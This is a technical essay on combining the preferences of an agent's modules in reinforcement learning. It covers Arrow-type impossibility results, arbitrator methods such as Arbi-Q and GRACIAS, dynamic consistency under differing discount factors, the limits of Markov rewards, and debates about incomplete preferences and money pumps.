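Methods for combining the parts' preferences usually give up independence. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built agents whose parts are moral theories, each weighted by how credible the designer finds it. To stop a theory from gaining influence just by using larger numbers, they divided each theory's Q-values by their typical spread across actions. They tested the agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it towards one person instead. The utilitarian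 part counts everyone harmed, while the deontological part counts only harm that the agent itself causes.

Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action, which the utilitarian part values at −300 and the deontological part at −10. The agent never chose this action, but in many cases adding it changed the agent's choice from flipping the switch to doing nothing.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the main track always has ten people on it and the utilitarian part has 60% of the weight. Without the doomsday action, the two ordinary actions differ by 2 units of spread for both parts, so the utilitarian part wins and the agent flips the switch. Adding the doomsday action shrinks that gap to 0.06 units for the utilitarian part but only to 0.22 for the deontological part, so the deontological part wins and the agent does nothing. To predict which of two actions such an agent will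 take, an observer has to know every other action it could take, including those that no part would ever recommend.

The spread also depends on which situations the agent encounters, and therefore on the other parts. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which this circularity prevents learning from settling, although learning did settle in their experiments. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the standard way of fitting a single reward to several people's judgements of a language model's answers also gives up independence, because the order of two answers in the fitted reward can depend on comparisons that involve other answers.

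Ecoffet and Lehman also tried an actual vote, in which each part has an equal budget of votes and learns to spend it to its own advantage. The doomsday action made no difference to this agent. But when an episode contained only one decision, each part spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the part with more weight won however little was at stake for it. The agent almost never chose a reasonable compromise between the parts. A household robot that voted this way would probably never sweep. Learning was also often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that such a vote can violate unanimity.

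Scale invariance can also be relaxed. If all Q-values were positive and programmers could multiply them but not shift them, a rule that ranks actions by the product of the modules' values would meet every other requirement. But a module's zero point is usually as arbitrary as its unit. Alternatively, each module could grade the actions as, say, good, acceptable or terrible, and the arbitrator could rank them by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. However, a similar impossibility result holds if the voters may have very different thresholds for each grade, as separately written modules might.

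The more common approach is to fix the scales in advance and add. A sum with fixed scales meets all the requirements except scale invariance, and it has the form that Harsanyi's theorem, restated in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), prescribes for combining several utility functions. But somebody has to decide how much crumb-free floor is worth one disturbed sleeper, before knowing all the situations in which the robot will apply that rate. Neither module's programmer can set the rate alone, because it concerns the whole robot, and it has to be revised whenever a new module uses different units. Fixing the scales makes addition meaningful, but designers can no longer combine modules without looking inside them.

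### Arbi-Q and the rabbit

Bhat and colleagues proposed to give up the ban on dictators instead. Their "benevolent dictator" would be a special module that decides among the others, but they did not specify how it should do so. Simpkins and Isbell turned the idea into an algorithm called Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner. Its actions are choices of a module. Each step goes as follows:

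1. The arbitrator selects a module, usually the one with the highest value in its own table for the current situation.
2. That module supplies an action, usually its top one, and the agent carries it out.
3. The arbitrator receives its own reward and updates the value of having selected that module.
4. Every module, including those that the arbitrator did not select, updates its Q-values from the action and its own reward.

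If the arbitrator selected module $m$ in situation $s$, received reward $r_{CA}$ and then selected module $m'$ in situation $s'$, it moves its old value $Q_{CA}(s,m)$ towards

$$r_{CA} + \gamma\, Q_{CA}(s', m').$$

This is the Sarsa rule from Q-decomposition, applied to modules instead of actions. It does not use the modules' Q-values. The arbitrator learns only from what happens when it gives a module control, and multiplying a module's rewards by ten does not change that module's top action.

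Simpkins and Isbell tested this on the rabbit that seeks food and avoids a wolf. The food module receives a reward of 1 for finding food and −0.1 on every other step. The wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 on every other step. The arbitrator receives 1 when the rabbit finds food, 0 when it meets the wolf, and 0.5 otherwise. After meeting the wolf, the rabbit reappears elsewhere and carries on.

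With these rewards, Arbi-Q eventually scored about as well as an agent that added the modules' Q-values. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as though a programmer had swapped in someone else's module. The adding agent settled at a clearly lower score, but Arbi-Q's score did not fall. Arbi-Q also learned equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning, because it doesn't rely on summing their Q-values.

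The result supports the claim about scale, but that claim already follows from the design. It's weaker evidence that Arbi-Q is the better agent overall, because Simpkins and Isbell scored both agents by the arbitrator's reward, which Arbi-Q was trained on and the adding agent never received.

Arrow's theorem still applies to Arbi-Q, but separately in each situation. Once learning has settled, each situation has its own dictator, which is the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module when it isn't. The rabbit can therefore never take an action that is second best for both modules, and Simpkins and Isbell list this first among the algorithm's limitations.

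Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the limitation matters. They retested Arbi-Q with neural networks in a rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. Reward scales did not affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and ended up with worse policies than their own method. In the rabbit world, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly, so the rabbit may die when the food module is in charge and doesn't eat when the predator module is. They also noticed that the original graphs used different horizontal scales, which hid how much more training Arbi-Q had needed than the adding agent.

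Gupta and colleagues' alternative, GRACIAS, has an arbitrator that gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. If all the weights are always equal, this is ordinary addition, and if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is Arbi-Q. The arbitrator can reduce the influence of a module whose Q-values are too large and still find compromises between modules. GRACIAS learned good policies in all three environments, including with badly mismatched reward scales. For the main comparison with mismatched scales, Gupta and colleagues deliberately picked rewards that made the adding agent do poorly. In Qbert, though, the adding agent failed even after they had searched for suitable scales. They believe this is because each module's importance varies from one situation to another, in which case no fixed set of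 scales would have been good enough.

### The cost of an overall reward

Both arbitrators need a reward for the agent's overall good, and whoever writes it must settle the trade-off between the modules that the designer had been able to leave open. Simpkins and Isbell consider this a small burden, though they admit that it isn't obvious how to write such a reward. They suggest asking why the rabbit should eat and avoid wolves at all (to live longer), or imagining the score in a video game.

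Their own reward shows how easily this can go wrong. A step earns 1 if the rabbit finds food, 0 if it meets the wolf, and 0.5 if neither happens. A rabbit that alternated between finding food and meeting the wolf would therefore average 0.5 per step, the same as one that hid forever. That trade-off may be acceptable in a game where the rabbit comes back to life, but few people would choose it for an animal that doesn't. An arbitrator with its own reward might also give the agent a goal that none of its modules has.

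Simpkins and Isbell argue that modules can still help when the designer can write a good overall reward, because an arbitrator has less to learn than a single policy trained on that reward. The rabbit's arbitrator chooses between modules rather than moves, so its table is half the size of a single learner's. Even with the two modules' own tables included, the modular agent needs only 58% as many values as the single learner. The saving grows if the arbitrator can ignore part of the situation, for example by using only the wolf's distance. It disappears if there are as many modules as actions and the arbitrator has to consider the whole situation.

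Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that modules can speed up learning even when each module has just as many situations to learn about as a single network. In Qbert, their modules received the same screen images as a single network, but the modular agent learned faster, probably because each module's reward gave more direct feedback on which actions had helped. It learned faster still when one module was already trained. The single network eventually reached about the same score, so the modular agent needed less experience but didn't end up playing much better.

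## Consistency over time and the limits of a single reward function

An agreed scale settles how much one part's reward counts against another's at a given moment, but not over time, because parts can have different discount factors. A designer may have good reasons for this, since a module that avoids collisions needs a horizon of only a few seconds, while one that limits battery wear needs a horizon of months. However, the guarantee for adding Sarsa values holds only if all the parts share a discount factor.

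An agent's parts can disagree solely because their discount factors differ. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies agents that act for several principals, the people who delegate decisions to them. In its example, Alice and Bob receive identical rewards, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. How long the agent should wait before moving on depends on whose discount factor it uses.

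### The procrastinating agent

An agent is dynamically consistent if its preference today about tomorrow's action matches its preference tomorrow. Suppose the agent is about to take a step, after which it can follow one of two courses of action, $x$ or $y$. If it now prefers the step followed by $x$ to the step followed by $y$, it must still prefer $x$ to $y$ after the step. An agent without this property makes plans and then abandons them, even when everything has gone as expected.

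Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how two consistent parts can make an inconsistent whole. Each day, an agent either plays or works. Its play part receives 0.5 for every day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Its work part receives 0.3 for every day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent ranks plans by the sum of the two parts' values:

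| Plan | Play part | Work part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work, so the agent plays. The next morning it has the same options with the same values, so it makes the same plan and plays again, and it does this every day. By the valuation it used on the first morning, it ends up with 1.00, the worst outcome of the four.

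On the first morning, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work on the second day is worth 0.27, so the agent intends to work. By the second morning, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3, so it now prefers to play. Either part alone would have kept to its plan, but the play part discounts a day's delay much more heavily than the work part does, so their relative values change overnight.

Sarsa got the agent out of the attractors, but it doesn't stop the procrastination. If each part learns with Sarsa, it correctly predicts what the whole agent will do. But today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so each part assigns the same value to the future whether the agent plays or works today. The agent therefore chooses play over work every morning, by 0.5 to 0.3.

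Inconsistency can also slow learning. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) covers single agents that discount the future in more general ways than by one constant factor. Its method accounts for changes in the best policy over time, and it reached high returns faster than an earlier method that did not.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Pitis's impossibility result

One might hope to fix the procrastinator with a different combination rule, but there is a strong argument for adding values. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weighted sum follows from three assumptions:

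1. Each part ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of some utility function $U_i$.
2. The whole ranks them by the expected value of a utility function $U$.
3. If every part is indifferent between two prospects, so is the whole.

Then, apart from a constant,

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n.$$

Under the third assumption, the whole's value for a prospect can depend only on the parts' values for it. For each part and for the whole, an even chance of two prospects is worth the average of the two. Only a linear function of the parts' values preserves these averages. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) points out that the weights in that function are positive if the whole must also share any preference on which the parts agree.

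The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, so the problem of scales behind the Arrow-type result remains. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions a long debate about the theorem's ethical meaning and whether it allows for fairness in distributing benefits. That debate matters less for software modules, which have no claim to a fair share, than for the people whose interests the modules represent.

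Pitis extends the question to decisions over time and proves that no rule for combining the parts into a whole meets all of the following requirements. The parts and the whole must be dynamically consistent, and their rankings of the courses of action available in a given state must not depend on how the agent got there. The whole must respect unanimity among its parts without simply copying one of them. The rule must also work for parts with any mix of discount factors.

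The core of the proof is short. Let $V_i(x)$ be part $i$'s value for a future $x$. By Harsanyi's theorem, the whole ranks futures by

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(x).$$

Now put one step in front of $x$. Part $i$'s value becomes $r_i + \gamma_i V_i(x)$, and the rewards $r_i$ are the same whichever future follows. Before the step, the whole therefore ranks the futures by

$$\sum_i w_i \gamma_i V_i(x).$$

Dynamic consistency requires the two sums to produce the same ranking. If the available futures are varied enough, this happens only when every part with a nonzero weight has the same discount factor. For the procrastinator, play and work count equally after the step but in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9 before it. Using different weights in different states wouldn't help, because the agent is in the same state every morning.

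Economists had found similar results for groups of people. According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that if a group's members discount a shared stream of consumption differently, any collective preference that respects unanimity is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time. *Monotone additive statistics* similarly concludes that when delays are uncertain, a group that respects unanimity and maximises expected discounted utility must have the same preference as one of its members. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) reports that some economists have avoided these results by weakening the unanimity requirement.

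### Letting the weights depend on the past

Pitis instead gives up the requirement that the past must not matter. After each step, the agent updates every part's weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the whole. The combined reward is the sum of the parts' rewards under the current weights. It therefore depends on the agent's history as well as on its present situation and action.

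Suppose the procrastinator starts with equal weights and uses $\gamma = 0.9$. After the first day, the work part's weight is still 1, but the play part's weight has fallen to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Another day of play is now worth 0.28, less than the 0.3 for work. So the agent works, as it planned to, and collects the full 3.20.

The agent must store one extra number for each part, its current weight. If the discount factors never change, it can store a count of the days instead. Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal found a counterpart in economics, which *On the time consistency of collective preferences* also describes. A group can be consistent without a dictator if its members' weights change over time according to a specific rule.

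This fix takes little computation, but the play part's weight keeps shrinking, and by the eleventh day it is about 0.003. If a day of play then became a hundred times as rewarding, it would still count for only 0.14, and the agent would go on working. The agent's preferences on its first day govern everything it does later, a problem Pitis discusses as first-period dictatorship. Two identical agents that started on different days could also act differently in the same situation. And a designer who adds a new module later has to choose its starting weight, which makes the modules less interchangeable.

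Whether to accept this depends partly on why consistency matters. *Decreasing Impatience* cites the economist Takashi Hayashi's argument that one should not necessarily demand dynamic consistency from a society whose preferences ignore history. That seems reasonable for a society whose later members never agreed to the original plan. It is less convincing for the procrastinator, whose parts have the same objectives every day. Even so, procrastinating hurts only the work part. Playing every day gives the play part 1.00, the most it can get. Playing for two days and then working would give the work part 2.43 instead of nothing, but it would give the play part 0.25 less. This plan raises the weighted total, but someone has to endorse those weights before calling the procrastination a mistake.

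### When the parts hold different beliefs

Parts can also disagree about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) looks for Pareto-optimal policies for a robot shared by principals who have different beliefs as well as different utility functions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs.

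In their example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, both expect 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, both expect

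$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27.$$

No fixed weighting of the two utilities produces this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Above 2/3 it gives Alice everything, and below 1/3 it gives Bob everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two of these options and could choose between them based on the colour, but then one of the principals would expect a utility of at most 20.

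Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that this principal assigned to what the robot has observed:

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{observations so far} \mid \text{actions so far}).$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. The calculation is the same as if a hidden coin toss had decided at the start whose beliefs and utilities were the real ones, and the robot were inferring the result. When the principals have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the robot maximizes Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

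Pitis's rule is similar, but it multiplies the weights by discount factors instead of probabilities. In both cases, the weights change according to a rule set at the start, which lets the agent carry out its original plan.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent and ran it in a grid world with two kinds of goal. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The first principal had given those eight successes a probability of 1 and the second had given them $0.8^8$, or about 17%, so the ratio of the principals' weights had shifted by a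 factor of about six in favour of the first.

In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had assigned this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored that weight, and any part that assigns zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses its influence in the same way.

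Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from every position to estimate how much reward the losing principal, in this case the second, could expect. The estimate stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. They point out that such a principal might be tempted to stop cooperating at that point, although the arrangement had looked attractive at the start.

The case for shifting weights is weaker for modules than for people. Alice and Bob both want the bet, and Critch and Russell assume that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree. There is no such agreement between modules, and accurate forecasts don't make a module's objective more important. If the robot's keep-quiet module were bad at predicting when the sleeper would wake up, its owner would want better predictions, not less weight on keeping quiet. Fixed weights on the objectives, with one corrected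 forecast for all of them, would probably serve the owner better.

### What a single reward function can express

Reinforcement learning usually relies on Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. Pitis's agent needs a reward that depends on more than these, at least when its changing weights are not part of the situation. Yet many researchers have accepted what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

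In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal moves at every position. A zigzag between them must then be optimal too, although the task forbids it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some Markov reward only if it consists of every policy that keeps to a list of permitted actions in each state. It follows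 that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues developed a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, and applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of these tasks had no suitable reward, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

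For agents made of parts, the most relevant result is by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Suppose the parts have the same discount factor, and a rule ranks policies by the expected total reward that each part would receive. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes several common rules:

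- maximise the total of whichever part does worst;
- satisfy the parts in strict order of priority;
- count how many parts reach a threshold;
- maximise one part's total once another's has reached a threshold.

For the first of these, suppose that at each step the agent can give one unit of reward to either of two parts. To maximise the lower of the two totals, it should favour the part that has received less so far, but a Markov reward has no record of how much each part has received.

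Skalse and Abate found similar limits for risk aversion and for tasks that depend on what the agent could still do. A risk-averse person may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or none. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can express the standard risk-averse versions of an existing reward. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" can be written as a reward for any single known environment. But finding that reward requires working out in advance which states allow a return, and the same reward may not work in another environment.

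Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. The agent's preferences must satisfy five conditions. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility:

1. Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
3. Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third never changes their order.
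4. Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and a third is worse, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the second.

These four already guarantee some kind of reward. The agent's reward for each step can be the change in the utility of its whole history, but the agent may need to remember that entire history to calculate it.

The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes the need for memory. If $u$ is the utility of a sequence of events, then adding a step $t$ in front of a sequence $h$ must give

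$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step, but it can't depend on what follows. The procrastinator violates this condition. It assigns a value of 3.20 to playing for a day and then working, and 3.00 to always working. Adding a day of play to the start of both plans changes their values to 3.18 and 3.20, which reverses their order. No discount factor that meets the condition can do this.

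Bowling and colleagues also prove that if discount factors above 1 are allowed, the fifth condition is equivalent to the following property: adding the same first step to two futures never changes how the agent ranks them. For an agent that ranks futures the same way whatever its past, this property is dynamic consistency.

### Defect or notation

These results can't be used to test whether an agent is coherent. The procrastinator plays every day, as would an agent whose reward was 1 for play and 0 for work. Skalse and Abate note that any fixed policy without randomness is optimal for some Markov reward. An observer can therefore detect the procrastinator's inconsistency only by comparing its behaviour with its plans or with the values of its parts.

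Conversely, some agents fail to fit a Markov reward only because the description of their situation leaves something out. Bowling and colleagues report a later result by Abel and others that enlarging the state in a simple way resolves cases like the one about directions. If the state includes the direction of the first move, a reward can penalise every departure from it. Pitis's agent likewise fits a single reward once its current weights are part of the state. In both cases, the agent's behaviour stays the same and only the description of the state changes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* makes a related distinction, treating rewards as the written form of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning.

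Designers can also have an agent optimise a quantity other than the sum of its rewards, such as the highest or lowest reward it receives. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows how to do this directly, without changing the reward function or the states. A search for new drugs may need only one excellent compound, so the highest reward matters more than the sum.

Other failures do affect what the agent does. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a limit on another can violate independence. Suppose the household robot must clean as well as possible while keeping the expected value for its keep-quiet module at −3 or above. There is an even chance that its battery will be flat, in which case it can only wait and vacuum later. Using the values from the robot's first table, it compares two plans:

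| Plan if the battery is charged | Expected cleaning value | Expected keep-quiet value |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | 7.4 | −3.0 |
| Sweep | 6.45 | −0.7 |

Both plans are within the limit, so the robot plans to vacuum. Then it finds that the battery is charged. Vacuuming now has a keep-quiet value of −6, which breaks the limit, so if the robot applies the limit again, it will sweep. It would then be abandoning its plan even though the plan had already allowed for a charged battery.

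Adding memory would let the robot stick to its plan, but its owner might not want that. The robot would vacuum next to the sleeper tonight because there had been a chance that its battery would be flat. The owner has to say whether the limit applies to each night or to the average over many nights. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that the main current methods for several objectives each handle such effects on only one timescale, although a single problem can involve more than one. A household might well want one limit for any single night and a stricter one for the average over a month.

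## Committees whose members can block a choice

An owner who sets a noise limit for each night in effect gives the keep-quiet module a veto. A designer can give every module a veto, so that the agent changes what it is doing only if no module ranks the change as worse. Nobody then has to decide how much cleaning is worth one disturbed sleeper, and multiplying a module's rewards by ten makes no difference. But the agent then has no ranking for many pairs of options.

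Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because it assumes that the whole ranks every pair of options. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves that when the combined ranking may leave some pairs unranked, any rule that meets Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions must be an oligarchy. This means that the whole ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every part in some fixed group does. The group can range from a single part, which is then a dictator, to all the parts, which makes the agent a committee that needs unanimous consent.

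This works badly for the household robot. The cleaning module ranks vacuuming above sweeping and sweeping above waiting, while the keep-quiet module has the opposite ranking, so every change is worse for one of them. If the robot is waiting at its dock, it stays there. If it was already vacuuming when the sleeper went to bed, it carries on. (A designer could also make stopping the default, so that vacuuming needs fresh consent at every step. The same two modules would then never vacuum near a sleeper.)

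### Gaps and money pumps

A committee of this kind violates completeness, the first of the expected-utility axioms, because its preferences have gaps, which are pairs of options that it neither ranks nor treats as equally good. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between sweeping and waiting, any improvement to waiting would make it prefer waiting. Suppose the sleeper will get up one step earlier, which raises the cleaning module's value for waiting from 4.8 to 5.3. That module still values sweeping at 8.1, so it still blocks the change from sweeping to waiting, and the gap remains.

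Writers on AI safety have often argued that capable agents will have no gaps. According to their coherence argument, an agent that doesn't maximise the expected value of a single utility function will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. They conclude that capable agents, because they will avoid dominated strategies, will maximise a utility function.

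The usual illustration is a money pump. The rabbit whose three modules vote by majority would leave the hedge for the clover, the clover for the burrow, and the burrow for the hedge. If every move uses energy, the rabbit ends up where it started with less energy.

That is a good argument against cyclic preferences, but an agent's preferences can have gaps without having cycles. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves what the coherence argument needs. The closest candidate, the complete class theorem, shows that an agent risks dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. In 2026, Thornley described the controversy as mostly settled in favour of this point, though people still repeat the original argument. He accepts that future agents may maximise expected utility for other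 reasons.

Doubts about completeness are much older than this debate. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) cites the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 considered completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

Another money pump exploits gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent swaps A for B, which it doesn't rank against A, and then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A. Its preferences permit both swaps but require neither, so whether it ends up with something worse than it had depends on how it chooses when it has no preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how the philosopher Johan Gustafsson first argues for completeness in this way and then uses completeness to argue for the other axioms. If the first argument fails, the later ones rest on an unsupported premise.

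### Why a unanimous committee is hard to exploit

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth showed how an agent could have gaps in its preferences and still be safe from money pumps. His example is an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushrooms on its pizza to neither, and both to just one. If it has only one topping, it won't swap it for the other.

Wentworth describes this agent as a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. The committee accepts a change only if both members consent, and each consents to any change that doesn't leave it worse off. No series of trades can then leave either member worse off than at the start, so no one can money-pump the agent.

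The same description fits any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The construction gives each member one dimension and places the options so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when at least one member ranks B higher than A and none ranks it lower. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

Such a committee's choices depend on its past. If it starts with a plain pizza and somebody offers mushroom first and pepperoni second, it ends up with mushroom, but it ends up with pepperoni if the offers come in the opposite order. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where earlier trades determine how wealth is spread among the traders. The traders will never agree on their own to redistribute it, so two markets with the same prices can go on to hold different portfolios.

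Wentworth left uncertainty for later, but a similar result already existed. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Robert Nau took a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and dropped the completeness axiom. The resulting agent's preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities, each of which can be thought of as a committee member. Nau assumes the other axioms, whereas Wentworth hoped to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the agent.

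Under uncertainty, such a committee can also choose a gamble over a sure option even though it prefers none of the gamble's outcomes to that option. Suppose one member counts slices with pepperoni and the other counts slices with mushrooms. They can have a pizza with four slices of each, or toss a coin to decide which topping goes on all ten slices of another pizza. Each member expects five slices from the coin toss, so both vote for it. But the committee would not have agreed to exchange the mixed pizza for either result, because one member would get nothing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that forbids such choices by requiring that an agent prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences have gaps over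 a rich enough range of options. A committee whose members all maximise expected utility satisfies independence and violates the new axiom.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sets out AI safety researcher Nate Soares's argument that an agent may be impossible to money-pump and still pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose an agent refuses to swap one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to swap one pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have left it with an extra mushroom.

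Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop this into an argument that a committee's members will agree in advance to fill the gaps. Their example is a shared pizza for the two of them. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
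| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John blocks any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Treating the committee's missing preferences as indifference doesn't work, because anchovy would then have to be exactly as good as both mushroom and pepperoni, yet the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose they get one offer each evening. On 20% of evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80% they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Because each can veto a trade, they refuse every offer. If they both gave up their vetoes, John would gain a lot but David would lose, because the trade David dislikes comes up four times as often as the one John dislikes.

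Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. John gives up the veto for certain, and David gives it up with a probability $q$ that keeps the total chance of anchovy at 80%:

$$0.2 + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
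| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Randomised contract | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The contract turns a 20% chance of mushroom into a 20% chance of pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both members prefer that, whatever scale their utilities are on. But any $q$ between 1/8 and 1/2 would also leave both better off, and John wants a higher $q$ than David does. They still have to bargain over $q$, so the problem of weighing one part against another remains in a milder form.

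The random draw happens once, when they sign the contract. If David has to give up the veto, the committee ranks pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom. If David keeps it, mushroom comes last and the committee never swaps the other two, as though they were equally good. Either way, a utility function can describe the committee's choices. Wentworth and Lorell argue, without a fully rigorous proof, that a contract of this kind is always available when preferences have gaps like these. In their view, only an agent that maximises a utility function has no reason to change its preferences.

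The draw also gives one member a reason to back out. John can expect only 1.0 if David keeps the veto, and David can expect only 2.2 if he loses it, each less than he could expect without a contract. People would need some way to bind themselves to the result, but with software modules the designer can simply enforce it.

Wentworth and Lorell raise several difficulties with their own proposal. The members must agree on which offers to expect. With $q$ at 1/4, John would refuse to sign if he expected to have mushroom on more than a third of evenings. If the members disagree, they might instead be able to bet, as Alice and Bob did over the colour of their cake. The members are also inconsistent, because they think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer, or evolution, could have done the planning for the members.

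Jesse Richardson tentatively doubts that randomising is enough to stop the committee from missing sure gains. It could fail, for example, if offers to swap mushroom for anchovy were the more common kind. John would then keep the veto with some probability, and in those cases the committee would turn down anchovy even when it could have swapped the anchovy for pepperoni a moment later.

### Thornley's alternative to the veto

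In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that an agent can collect these gains without filling the gaps in its preferences. The veto rule makes the agent keep what it has whenever it lacks a preference, but that is only one way to handle a gap. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, and otherwise chooses freely among options it doesn't rank.

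Suppose an agent has mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule forbids it from keeping the mushroom, because that would turn down a route to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom. So it takes the anchovy, and can then either keep it or swap it for pepperoni. If an agent starts with pepperoni and accepts anchovy, the rule forbids it from then swapping the anchovy for mushroom, so the money pump against preference gaps doesn't work either.

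No utility function describes this agent, because it reliably chooses pepperoni over mushroom but may choose either way between anchovy and each of them. Thornley concedes that the agent must look far enough ahead to see that it could make the two swaps in sequence. That seems a modest requirement, since, as Richardson observes, it would be strange for training to make an agent good at avoiding dominated strategies but leave it short-sighted.

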